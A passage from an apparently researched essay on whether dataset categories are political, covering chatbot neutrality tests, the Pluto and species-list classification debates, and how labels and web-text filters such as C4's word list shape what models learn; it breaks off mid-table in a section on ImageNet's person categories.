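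Developers now test chatbots for political balance in a similar way. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test made up of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing sides, such as asking for an argument for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and then one for the Republicans'. A language model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the chatbot refused either request. Anthropic rated its Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, which is a reason for caution, but Anthropic released the test so that others could run it.

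Auditors would struggle to learn from the training data whether a chatbot writes weaker essays for one political side. They could count the left-wing and right-wing pages in a corpus and still not know, especially since post-training changes how the chatbot answers.

The United States government has taken a similar approach to the AI it buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can show that it complies by disclosing its instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results, and the order tells officials to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. In December 2025 the Office of Management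 and Budget told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

Testing outputs does not avoid disputes about categories, however. *Gender Shades* had to sort people by gender and skin tone. A test built around two American parties can miss unfairness to views that neither party holds. The executive order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, a label many people would dispute. Anyone who tests for neutrality must first decide which questions have two reasonable sides.

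### Tracing a fault to its source

The strongest evidence against relying on model audits alone also comes from face analysis. *Saving Face* tested how well the same services guessed people's ages. Microsoft's gap between groups was only 0.25 points for gender, which auditors had already tested publicly, but 29.47 points for age. Amazon's gap for age was 29.10 points. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only the tasks that have been publicly tested. An auditor with access to the training data might have looked for a shortage of darker-skinned women, which could affect both tasks, without having to think of every test in advance.

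Defenders of data audits add that outsiders who see only a model's mistakes can't tell what caused them. Suppose a chatbot writes weaker essays for Republicans than for Democrats. The cause might be the web pages it learned from, a quality filter that removed some of them, the preferences of the people who rated its answers, or a hidden instruction. Each cause would need a different fix. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) cites research on how unbalanced data and skewed labels produce unequal results, and concludes that oversight has to cover the mixture of training data as well as the model's outputs.

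When developers keep their training data private, researchers have to study other data instead. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* gives the example of the *Washington Post*, which analysed C4, a public collection of web text, because it could not examine the data behind ChatGPT. The analysis could reveal what such collections tend to contain, but not which pages caused a particular answer from ChatGPT.

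People who prefer model audits can answer that outsiders don't need to find the cause of a fault, as long as the developer does. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ reduced their errors without an outside audit of their training data. This reply is good when the fault is easy to measure and the company has a reason to fix it. It is weaker when a company fixes a fault in one task but not in another, because outsiders then have to discover each fault separately.

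Tests of a model's behaviour also cannot reveal some of the wrongs done in making it. A face classifier may be equally accurate for everyone even though its developer collected the photographs without permission, or paid the people who labelled them too little to live on.

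## Whether having to choose makes a classification political

Many arguments that taxonomies are political start from the fact that somebody had to choose the categories. A mathematical result from 1969 supports this premise much more than it supports the conclusion.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe considered how similar two things are if nobody assumes that some properties matter more than others. A simple measure is the number of classes that contain both. By this measure, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, so people call the result the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

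Take two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. A class is any set of these birds. Each bird can be in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes: the empty class, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. Two of the eight contain both swans, two contain swan A and the duckling, and two contain swan B and the duckling.

The same happens with any number of objects. For n objects there are 2ⁿ classes. A class that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. With ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 classes.

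Similarity appears once some classes count for more than others. Suppose someone who cares about colour gives the class of white birds, {A, B}, a weight of 5 and every other class a weight of 1.

| Pair | Classes that contain both | Number of classes | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan A and swan B | {A, B}, {A, B, D} | 2 | 6 |
| Swan A and the duckling | {A, D}, {A, B, D} | 2 | 2 |
| Swan B and the duckling | {B, D}, {A, B, D} | 2 | 2 |

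The swans now resemble each other more than either resembles the duckling. But someone who gave the weight of 5 to {A, D}, perhaps because those two birds hatched on the same farm, would find that swan A resembles the duckling more than it resembles the other swan.

Leaving out a class such as "swan A or the duckling" because nobody needs a word for it amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Comparing only ordinary features such as colour does the same to all other features. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, that neither can hear well, and that the list of such similarities is endless. People ignore these similarities because they already treat them as unimportant.

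The theorem shows that logic alone gives no reason to prefer one grouping over another, but it doesn't establish where the weights come from or that anybody chose them. Evolution probably gave people some of these weights, since those who didn't see tigers as similar to each other were less likely to survive.

### Who supplies the weights

One reply to the theorem, in line with Davis's argument about categories, is that properties should be weighted by how much they help us predict. "Swan" deserves more weight than "swan A or the duckling" because someone who learns that a bird is a swan can predict its size and diet.

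The counter-reply is that somebody still has to choose what to predict. Four animals are enough to show how much this matters.

| Question | Salmon | Shark | Dolphin | Cow | Best grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it end up in a fishing net at sea? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Cow apart from the rest |
| Does it breathe air? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Dolphin with cow, salmon with shark |
| Do mothers feed their young on milk? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Dolphin with cow, salmon with shark |
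| Does it have bones? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Shark apart from the rest |

A fisher who wants to know what the net might bring up should group the dolphin with the salmon and the shark. A rescuer who finds an animal tangled in the net needs to know whether it can breathe under water, so they should group the dolphin with the cow. Someone who studies skeletons should set the shark apart, because its skeleton is cartilage. Someone who studies ancestry should also set the shark apart, because a salmon is more closely related to a cow than to a shark.

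No grouping is best for every question, but once someone has asked a question, the facts determine the answer, and it is the same for everybody. Some groupings are also useful for answering questions that nobody had in mind when drawing them. Dolphins and cows both breathe air and produce milk because they inherited both traits from the same ancestors. In *Pluto isn't a planet for the same reason whales aren't fish*, Wong (2026) argues that this kind of history helps mark out natural categories among minerals and planets as well as animals.

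*Pluralism about Kinds and the Role of Non-Epistemic Values*, a 2022 conference abstract, proposes that epistemic values identify which kinds there are. Because there are more kinds than anyone has the resources to study, other values can help decide which ones scientists focus on. On this view, a person's interests can determine which question they ask without making the answer any less true.

A classification is not value-laden, let alone political in the strict sense, just because somebody had to choose it. A biologist who groups animals by ancestry out of curiosity about evolution has chosen a question, but aims only to explain. The fisher's grouping serves a practical aim but normally affects nobody's rights. It could become political if a law banned fishing in a bay and a court had to decide whether a dolphin counted as a fish.

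### The periodic table

Chemists order the elements by the number of protons in the nucleus. Mendeleev based his 1869 table mainly on atomic weights, but he put the heavier tellurium before iodine because iodine behaves like chlorine and bromine. Physicists later found that tellurium has 52 protons and iodine 53. Mendeleev could not have known this, so the match is good evidence that the order did not depend on his preferences.

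Most periodic tables put helium above neon because both are unreactive gases, even though helium has two outer electrons, like magnesium and calcium. Chemists disagree about this placement and about where to put hydrogen. The table is underdetermined in these places, though hardly anywhere else. It is not value-laden to any important degree, because the people who disagree about helium all want the arrangement that best explains how elements behave. It is also not political in the strict sense, because moving helium to another column doesn't change anyone's rights.

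American and Soviet scientists argued for decades about who had discovered some of the heaviest elements and could name them. The dispute was about credit and national prestige, and both sides agreed that element 104 came after element 103.

### The vote on Pluto

In 2005 astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body with more mass than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, Eris seemed to be one too, and other bodies might also qualify. Geophysicists wanted to define a planet by its own properties, especially being round, while specialists in orbits wanted the definition to include a body's role in the solar system (Zachar and Kendler, 2012, *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*).

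In a working group of the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the body that names celestial objects, seven members wanted to keep Pluto as a planet, seven did not, and seven wanted several kinds of planet. Perek (2006) reports in *The IAU Resolutions on Planet Definition* that the group agreed on the science but not on "social and cultural issues, such as the status of Pluto". The IAU then appointed a committee that included a historian and a popular science writer, and asked it to balance the facts against "the need for social acceptance of any change".

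On 16 August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU, 2006) published a draft definition that would have given the solar system twelve planets, including Pluto. Eight days later its members approved a narrower one. According to the IAU's announcement of the results (2006), a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. Members voted 237 to 157 to make Pluto the model for a new class of dwarf planets, then rejected the name "plutonian objects" by 186 to 183.

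The definition of a planet was underdetermined by the facts. Both sides knew that Pluto was round and had not cleared its orbit, but they disagreed about which fact should count. The definition was also partly value-laden, since the committee was told to consider whether the public would accept the result. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre notes in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (2012) that the ancient Greeks drew the boundary elsewhere, counting the Sun and the Moon among seven planets. They were wrong about what orbits what, but that was a factual error that a vote could not have corrected.

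The definition is harder to call political in the strict sense. Some astronomers did feel they had lost something. Only a few hundred of the IAU's 9,000 members were present for the vote, and more than 300 people signed a petition refusing to use the definition. Zachar and Kendler think the critics mainly objected that the wrong specialists had been given authority. That dispute is about people's standing, but it is confined to one profession and is more about who made the decision than what they decided.

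On 28 April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a United States Senate committee that he was in the "Make Pluto a Planet Again" camp. The German broadcaster n-tv, in *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026), attributes his position chiefly to national honour, because Pluto was the only planet discovered by an American. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*, warns that a wider definition could add more than 100 planets, including the Moon.

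National pride is a non-epistemic value, and many people would call Isaacman's campaign political. But changing the definition would not by itself give Americans any new right or benefit. At the same hearing, Isaacman defended a proposal to cut NASA's science budget by 46%, which would affect people's jobs regardless of how astronomers classified Pluto. The definition would become political in the strict sense if governments funded missions based on whether their destination was a planet.

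Zachar and Kendler compare the Pluto decision with a higher-stakes one by American psychiatrists. In December 1973, the trustees of their professional association removed homosexuality from the list of mental disorders. Opponents forced a referendum of the membership, and 58% of voters upheld the decision.

Here too, the outcome depended partly on a definition. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed that a mental disorder must involve distress or impaired functioning. Many gay people had neither, and one study had found no psychological difference between gay men and a matched group of heterosexual men. Some of Spitzer's opponents called homosexuality a disorder because they considered it less than optimal. Spitzer answered that, by that standard, they would also have to classify racism and religious fanaticism as disorders.

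Both decisions involved a vague concept, rival groups of experts, a new definition and a disputed vote, but their effects were very different. Pluto's orbit is the same whatever astronomers call it, but people had used the diagnosis of homosexuality to justify discrimination, and living with it changed what it was like to be gay. The psychiatric classification was clearly political in the strict sense, and the astronomical one hardly was. People had to choose in both cases, so the need to choose cannot explain the difference.

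### Species lists in conservation law

Species lists are a harder case because they describe animals and plants but also affect what people can do. A government may protect a species but not a local variety of it, so splitting one species into two can determine whether someone is allowed to hunt an animal or build where it lives.

In 2017 the Australian researchers Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis complained in the journal *Nature* that taxonomists kept revising species without oversight and that this harmed conservation. They proposed that an international scientific union set up committees to review taxonomic papers, which would "restrict the freedom of taxonomic action". They also argued that splitting species encourages trophy hunters to pursue small populations and draws too much money to finely split groups of animals.

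A large group of taxonomists rejected the plan in *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation* (Thomson, Pyle and colleagues, 2018). They replied that Garnett and Christidis had no evidence for these harms. Funding, for example, does not simply follow the number of species. Fishes make up 11% of the species protected under the United States Endangered Species Act but receive 61% of the government's money. The taxonomists also feared that a supervisory body could divide or merge species to suit "conservation, economic significance, or political agendas".

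In *Science-based taxonomy still needs better governance*, Garnett and Christidis (2018) answered that they wanted proposed species tested before acceptance, not before publication. They warned that lawyers would step in if taxonomists did not. A legal foundation had already petitioned the United States government to adopt a single definition of species, based on interbreeding, for its endangered species law.

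Both sides feared political interference and accepted that the facts did not settle every case. Thomson and colleagues acknowledged that taxonomists who agree on the facts can still classify organisms differently. Two years later, Thomson and Pyle joined Garnett and Christidis in writing *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* (Garnett, Christidis and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that drawing the limits of a species is "not a fully objective decision", and that a listing can affect conservation spending, trade, development and local livelihoods. Even so, their first principle was that the list must be free from political and economic considerations.

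These positions are compatible. A species list can have political effects even if nobody considered politics when drawing it up, just as a judge's ruling affects people's rights even if the judge ignores who will gain from it. The proposal for a single list has since become popular. *Widespread support for a global species list with a formal governance system* reports "a surprisingly high degree of agreement" among taxonomists, other scientists and users of their lists.

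Keeping values out of the list is more difficult. For *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, Garnett, Johnston and colleagues (2026) contacted 122 expert groups that help assess which species are in danger of extinction, and 116 replied. Some groups accept a proposed new species on fairly modest evidence, because it might die out while scientists wait for more. Others demand stronger evidence to avoid spending scarce money on a species that turns out not to be distinct. The groups can use biology to judge how likely each mistake is, but deciding which would be worse depends on their values.

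Values can affect the answer as well as the choice of question. Two groups could ask the same question about the same animals and reach different answers because they require different amounts of evidence. But the survey found no sign that any group had split or merged species for financial gain, so the influence of values did not imply corruption.

All three senses of "political" therefore apply to some species lists, most clearly where a boundary is contested and the law depends on it. The countries that belong to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, have still not fully agreed whether Africa has one species of elephant or two. Any member country may have political reasons to resist changing the treaty's lists. Of the 82 expert groups concerned with species the treaty covers, 68 used different taxonomic lists from the treaty's.

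Most entries are much less disputed. None of the groups responsible for plants or invertebrates mentioned a dispute about taxonomy. Even for mammals and birds, studies disagree about whether dividing a species usually raises its official extinction risk. A species list can therefore contain a few political boundaries and many more that nobody has reason to dispute.

### If every taxonomy is political

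If "political" means only that somebody had to choose, then helium's column in the periodic table, the definition of a planet and the racial categories of apartheid all count as political, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

Defenders of the broad use can answer that a claim true of every taxonomy can still inform someone who believed otherwise. An engineer who assumes that the race categories in UTKFace are natural learns something from hearing that people chose them. But the claim works only as a general warning. It does not help the engineer decide which dataset to examine first, and a company could even use it as an excuse to keep its own categories, since any replacement would be political too.

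A stronger answer is that taxonomies can be political to different degrees. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about chatbots in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They say complete neutrality is impossible because a moderate position is still a position, and because staying silent tends to help the stronger side. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and suggest eight ways to get closer to neutrality.

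A chatbot can refuse to answer, for instance, or present every reasonable view, or answer and label its own bias. A developer can also aim for what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M is the model, x is a question, and K and L are information about two different users. Someone in a conservative state who asks where to register to vote should get much the same help as someone in a liberal state. Refusing to answer treats all sides alike but could prevent members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting every reasonable view requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable.

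When Fisher and colleagues tested several models on questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented a range of views in 99.3% of its answers. Llama 3.3 took a side without disclosing it in 8.1% of answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.81%. Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, a person who wanted a balanced answer would have had reason to avoid R1.

Measuring degrees also requires categories. The researchers decided that questions about universal human rights need a direct answer and that questions of political opinion need several viewpoints, choices they described as subjective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of the questions about rights, which is a fault only if one agrees that those rights are not a matter of opinion. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and a small human check found 75% agreement, so the large gaps between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

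Taxonomies need a separate scale for each of the three senses. A classification is more underdetermined if more rival groupings would answer the same question equally well. It is more value-laden if a change in people's aims would alter it more. It is more political in the strict sense if people have more to lose from it and find it harder to avoid or appeal against.

How much choice a classification involves and how much it affects people can vary independently. Astronomers had a lot of room for choice in defining a planet, but the definition affects few people's interests. A genetic diagnosis may leave almost no room for choice and still cause someone to lose their insurance. Someone who wants to know which categories could do the most harm should therefore ask first what depends on them, and then how freely their makers chose.

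## Whether a dataset's categories shape what a model learns

A dataset's categories can serve as the labels a model learns to give, and they can also determine which pictures or pages enter the training set and how many of each kind. ImageNet's categories did both. For example, its makers searched for pictures of whippets and then kept "whippet" as the label. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change one while holding the other constant.

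### The same pictures with broader labels

*What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) describes an experiment that kept the 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet's competition and changed only the labels. The competition's 1,000 categories come from the bottom of WordNet's tree. The researchers merged them into 127 broader ones by moving up the tree, so a macaque, for example, might be labelled just "monkey". They trained one copy of AlexNet, an early neural network for recognising pictures, on each set of labels, and then trained both copies further on other tasks.

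Cutting ImageNet's categories from 1,000 to 127 removed only about a sixth to a fifth of the benefit of training on it. On a test of locating objects in photographs, a network trained on all 1,000 categories scored 58.3, one trained on 127 scored 55.5, and one with no ImageNet training scored 41.3. For recognising scenes, the scores were 52.2, 48.7 and 35.7. Networks trained on 753 or 918 categories recognised scenes and actions better than the one trained on all 1,000.

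The network trained on broad labels had also learned distinctions that nobody had labelled. To test this, the researchers took a picture and found the other pictures that the network represented most similarly. If a macaque's closest matches are macaques, the network has separated macaques from other monkeys without a label for them. By this measure, it was only about 15% less accurate on the fine categories than a network trained on the fine labels.

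They also tested the reverse, whether a network trained on fine labels had learned the broad groups. It had for mammals, birds and fruit, whose members look alike, but not for tools or home appliances, which are grouped by purpose rather than appearance. This suggests that a label adds little unless the grouping is hard to see in the pictures.

The experiment used one network design that developers have long since replaced, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their test tasks may have been too similar to ImageNet. Later work shows that categories can be too broad. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reduced ImageNet to 11 classes. A network trained on these alone was worse at matching pictures of the same fine category than a network trained without any labels. But adding the 11 labels to the label-free method raised the share of pictures whose closest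 match was correct from 42.8% to 51.4%. *Grafit* (2020) tested on more datasets whether networks trained only on coarse categories could tell fine ones apart. One of these datasets sorts living things at seven levels, from 6 kingdoms to 8,142 species.

These results concern what a network can distinguish internally, but a finished classifier can only answer with the labels its developer gave it. A network trained on faces might represent many differences between people, but if the developer used UTKFace's race labels, it will still put every face into one of five groups. ImageNet Roulette could call someone a kleptomaniac only because that word was among its labels. The choice of labels therefore matters most when people use the labels themselves, and much less when a developer discards them and trains the network for something else.

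### Biases learned without labels

If a model's prejudices came only from labels, training it without labels would remove them. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested two models trained without labels on pictures from the ImageNet competition. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel in a picture, and SimCLRv2 learned to recognise altered copies of the same picture.

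They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair, say, men with careers and women with family. A model has no reaction time, so the researchers measured how similarly it represented different pictures. For a picture w of a man or a woman,

s(w) = average similarity of w to career pictures − average similarity of w to family pictures

d = (average s for men − average s for women) / standard deviation of s

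An effect size (d) of 0 means a model associates men and women equally with careers, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. iGPT and SimCLRv2 both associated careers more with men, with d values of 0.62 and 0.74. Both models also associated white people with tools and Black people with weapons, with values of 0.86 and 1.38.

Steed and Caliskan found eight of the 15 human biases they tested for in at least one model, including the harmless preference for flowers over insects. The other seven tests produced no significant results. The general test of attitudes to white and Black Americans even gave results in the opposite direction to the human bias, with values of −0.62 and −0.57, but it used only six pictures per group. Several tests had fewer than ten pictures per group, so they could easily have missed a bias. Steed and Caliskan also used a lenient threshold that random data would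 pass about one time in ten. Across 15 tests of two models, chance alone would produce about three positive results. They found at least 13, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it may explain some of the weaker results.

The bias probably comes from the pictures themselves. Earlier researchers found that men in such datasets often appear with suits and ties, and women with flowers in casual settings. A model can learn which things appear together without anyone labeling the pictures. *A Study on the Distribution of Social Biases* (2022) adds that label-free methods need so much data that developers often cannot check it for such patterns.

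Even without the labels, ImageNet's categories influenced which people and objects were in the pictures the models trained on, because its makers had used those categories to search for the pictures. The experiment shows that biases can persist without labels, but not how much different search terms would have changed them.

Text shows a similar pattern. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a public collection of web text. They also tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4, with 294,000 questions that compared people from different ethnic groups. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver, although the story didn't give the answer. The model's choices tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs.

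In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The dataset's makers had not sorted ethnic groups into good and bad. This is a correlation for two groups, and the researchers did not train another model on different text to see whether its answers would change.

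### Sorting web pages by topic and format

If developers sort web pages into topics for pretraining, the categories affect a language model only through the number of pages it gets from each, because the model does not learn to name a page's topic in pretraining.

WebOrganizer, a system by Wettig and colleagues, gives every web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topics include health, history, politics, games, home and hobbies, and fashion and beauty. Mathematics comes under "Science & Technology", while "Industrial" combines manufacturing, mining, farming and utilities. The formats describe a page's style and purpose. They include academic writing, tutorials, question-and-answer forums, comment sections and creative writing. Instructions for pruning roses, for example, would be a tutorial about home and hobbies.

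The small classifier that labelled the pages learned first from a million labels by one language model, then from 80,000 by a much larger one. The team then drew 29 billion tokens from the same corpus in different proportions and trained a one-billion-parameter model on each selection. The model trained on the original proportions averaged 51.6% on nine tests. Choosing better proportions of topics raised the average to 53.7%, choosing better proportions of formats raised it to 53.4%, and doing both raised it to 54.6%.

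These averages include some losses. The topic mixture raised the score on a set of easier school science questions from 62.2% to 70.3%, but lowered the score on the common-sense test HellaSwag from 57.5% to 56.2%, even though the team had chosen the mixture partly to improve that score.

The names of the categories seem to matter much less than the proportions. The team also had a program divide the pages into 24 clusters of similar text, with no names or definitions. Choosing better proportions of these clusters raised the average to 53.2%, almost as much as the topics did. The clusters mostly followed subject matter and did not separate formats, so people contributed something by treating format as a separate category. But combining topics with formats creates 576 groups, and some of the extra gain may come from having more groups to adjust.

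Wettig and colleagues write that there are "many valid ways to define web taxonomies". Their choice among these had limited consequences here, since a very different division of the same pages gave a similar average. They also warn that their predictions rest on a few small training runs and may not hold for larger models.

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to select training pages without naming topics. A program arranges the pages in a tree of clusters, and a language model rates a sample of pages from a cluster for educational quality. If nearly all are good, the program keeps the whole cluster, and if nearly all are bad, it discards the cluster. Otherwise it divides the cluster and repeats the process with the parts. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models in three sizes, and the models trained on the selected pages did better on eight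 common tests than those trained on a random selection. Somebody still had to write the rating model's instructions on what counts as educational, so the value judgement is in those instructions instead of in a list of topics.

### Sorting by subject, difficulty and correctness

*Essential-Web v1.0* sorts pages in twelve ways, divided into five groups. Its makers borrowed several of the twelve, including the finer page types, which come from WebOrganizer's formats.

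| Group | What the labels record | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Broad subject; finer subject; finest subject | 0.88; 0.81; 0.64 |
| Educational objective | Kind of thinking required; how abstract the knowledge is | 0.73; 0.62 |
| Type of page | Broad type; finer type | 0.86; 0.85 |
| Quality | Depth of reasoning; educational level; technical correctness | 0.67; 0.88; 0.52 |
| Copying faults | Errors in extracting the text; missing text | 0.74; 0.66 |

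Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled 104.6 million pages. The team used a sample of these labelled pages to train a model about one-sixtieth the size, which labelled the whole collection in about a week on 512 processors.

The agreement scores compare Qwen's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two models counted as agreeing if they shared any label, regardless of the order in which they listed their labels. The models usually agreed on a page's topic, but much less often on whether the page was correct. High agreement among them would not prove that people would agree with them, since language models may share the same mistakes.

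Essential AI then tested whether its categories helped. It trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of general web text, then on another 80 billion tokens from one of several selections. The general text had already passed a filter that favours pages resembling instructions and answers. For computer science, it started from a model also trained on code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on parts of MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

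| Subject of the test | General web text | Pages chosen by category | Pages chosen by category and the instruction filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.2 |
| Computer science | 32.0 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Science and engineering | 27.7 | 29.1 | 34.5 |

These questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Choosing pages by category alone or by the instruction filter alone made little difference on these tests, but combining the two helped a good deal. The computer science comparison is less exact than the others because the last selection also included mathematics pages.

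Categories had a much clearer effect on mathematics. Pages about mathematics make up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, so general text contains few of them. On a test of school word problems, the model trained on general text scored 4.8%, and the one trained on mathematics pages that showed reasoning and seemed correct scored 21.3%. A model trained on FineMath, an existing collection made with a classifier for mathematics, scored 26.4%.

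When Essential AI applied its own labels to FineMath, only 61.9% of the documents counted as mathematics, while others were about physics or economics. A broader definition of mathematics may therefore have been more useful for solving word problems. The comparison does not settle this, because FineMath's makers also used software to preserve formulas that ordinary copying damages.

### Whose writing filters remove

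Developers also rely on categories when they filter web text for harm or quality, and these filters can remove some people's writing more than others'. C4's developers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. According to Dodge and colleagues, this reduced the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million. It lost about 8% of its pages but 21% of its text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

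Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page and found that the word list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The list also removed a disproportionate number of pages about gay, lesbian and transgender people. A word list cannot distinguish an insult from a friendly use of the same word, or pornography from a discussion of sexual identity.

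C4 was also geographically uneven. Its pages came mostly from servers in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages, there were about 340 from India and 3 from Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough indication of where a writer is from, since a Nigerian writer's website may run on an American server.

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same text, about 100,000 English pages in each of five samples from Common Crawl. They searched for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped these people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" included people from former colonies as well as some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows five of the filters and the percentage of text mentioning each group that each filter removed.

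| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Google's Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Likeness to pages recommended on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

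Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters affect women most, which is true of the word list and the profanity classifier. But the two quality filters removed a larger share of the text about men, and far more text overall. Women accounted for about 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. If mentions fell in proportion to the text, their share would be 21.2% after the word list and 24.7% after the Reddit-based filter. A developer who used both of these filters would probably end up with a larger share of text about women than before.

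The study counted the people mentioned on pages, not the people who wrote them. A male journalist may have written a page about a famous actress, and most people are not in Wikidata. The dialect figures for C4 are better evidence about whose writing is removed, though they depend on an automatic guess about the writer.

### From a changed corpus to a changed model

The studies of C4's word list and of the seven filters measured how filtering changed the text, but did not train models on the result. Wettig and colleagues trained models on text selected by two quality filters. One of these, FineWeb-Edu, favours educational pages. It raised the score on MMLU, which tests academic questions, from 30.3% to 34.3%, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests everyday ones, from 57.5% to 56.0%.

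They then tested how much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit came from changing the mixture of topics and formats rather than from choosing better pages. They copied the proportions that the filter had produced, but picked pages at random within each group. This achieved 84% of the filter's average gain, but only 35% for the other filter, which favours pages resembling instructions and answers. "Quality" in FineWeb-Edu's sense is therefore largely a preference for certain subjects and kinds of writing, while the other filter depends more on differences between individual pages. The other filter also kept more pages about games and entertainment, more comment sections and more creative writing.

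Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, looked for a simpler link between a corpus and the resulting model. They compared how often words occur in the training text and in a test, using the formula

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is a word's share of the words in the test, and P(w) is its share in the training text. Suppose a test consists of two words, each used half the time. If each makes up a quarter of the training text, the UCE is 2 bits. If each makes up an eighth, the UCE is 3 bits. A lower UCE means the test's words are more common in the training text.

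The team trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on several public collections. Collections with a lower UCE produced more accurate models on all ten tests in this comparison. FineWeb-Edu, a newer collection with a reputation for quality, produced less accurate models than the older C4 on four tests of everyday knowledge and common sense, as expected from its vocabulary.

These collections differ in other ways too, so the researchers also varied the vocabulary within one collection, FineWeb-Edu. They kept the fifth of its pages that best matched the words of seven tests, and trained a model on 70 billion tokens from those pages. This mostly improved performance on the seven tests, where the model averaged 61.85%, compared with 59.12% for a model trained on random pages. On four other tests, the averages were 43.40% and 42.60%, a difference small enough to be noise.

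Kim and colleagues point out that counting words ignores grammar and the way facts combine. Their measure did not predict scores in arithmetic, grammar or languages other than English. They also chose pages using the tests themselves, so their gains are the most we could expect from such matching. They did not check whether the effect remains after post-training.

They did not study dialects either, but their results suggest how a filter could disadvantage the people whose writing it removes. If a word list deletes 42% of pages in African American English, that dialect's words and spellings become rarer in the training text, and a model may become worse at understanding the people who use them. Those people could reasonably object, which would make the list political in the strict sense. The evidence for the deletions is strong, since Dodge and colleagues measured them directly. The prediction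 that a model would understand these people less well is based on other tests, and post-training on conversations in the dialect could reduce the effect.

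## Whether audits change datasets and the people who build them

An audit of training data can improve a model only if somebody acts on it, by repairing the dataset, withdrawing it or working differently next time. The image datasets ImageNet, 80 Million Tiny Images, MS-Celeb-1M and LAION-5B all changed after well-known audits. The dates show whether the audit came first, but a change that follows an audit may have another cause. These cases are famous because the datasets changed, so they can't show how often audits lead to change.

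### ImageNet's categories of people

Yang and colleagues, including two of the people who had built ImageNet, began auditing its 2,832 categories of people in September 2018. In January 2019 they stopped downloads of everything except the 1,000 categories used in its competition.

Twelve graduate students from four countries marked a category as unsafe if its name was offensive in itself, such as a racial slur, or could offend when misapplied, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Online workers then rated how easily each remaining name called up a mental picture, from 1 to 5. The team treated any category that averaged below 4 as impossible to show in a picture.

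| | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All categories of people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
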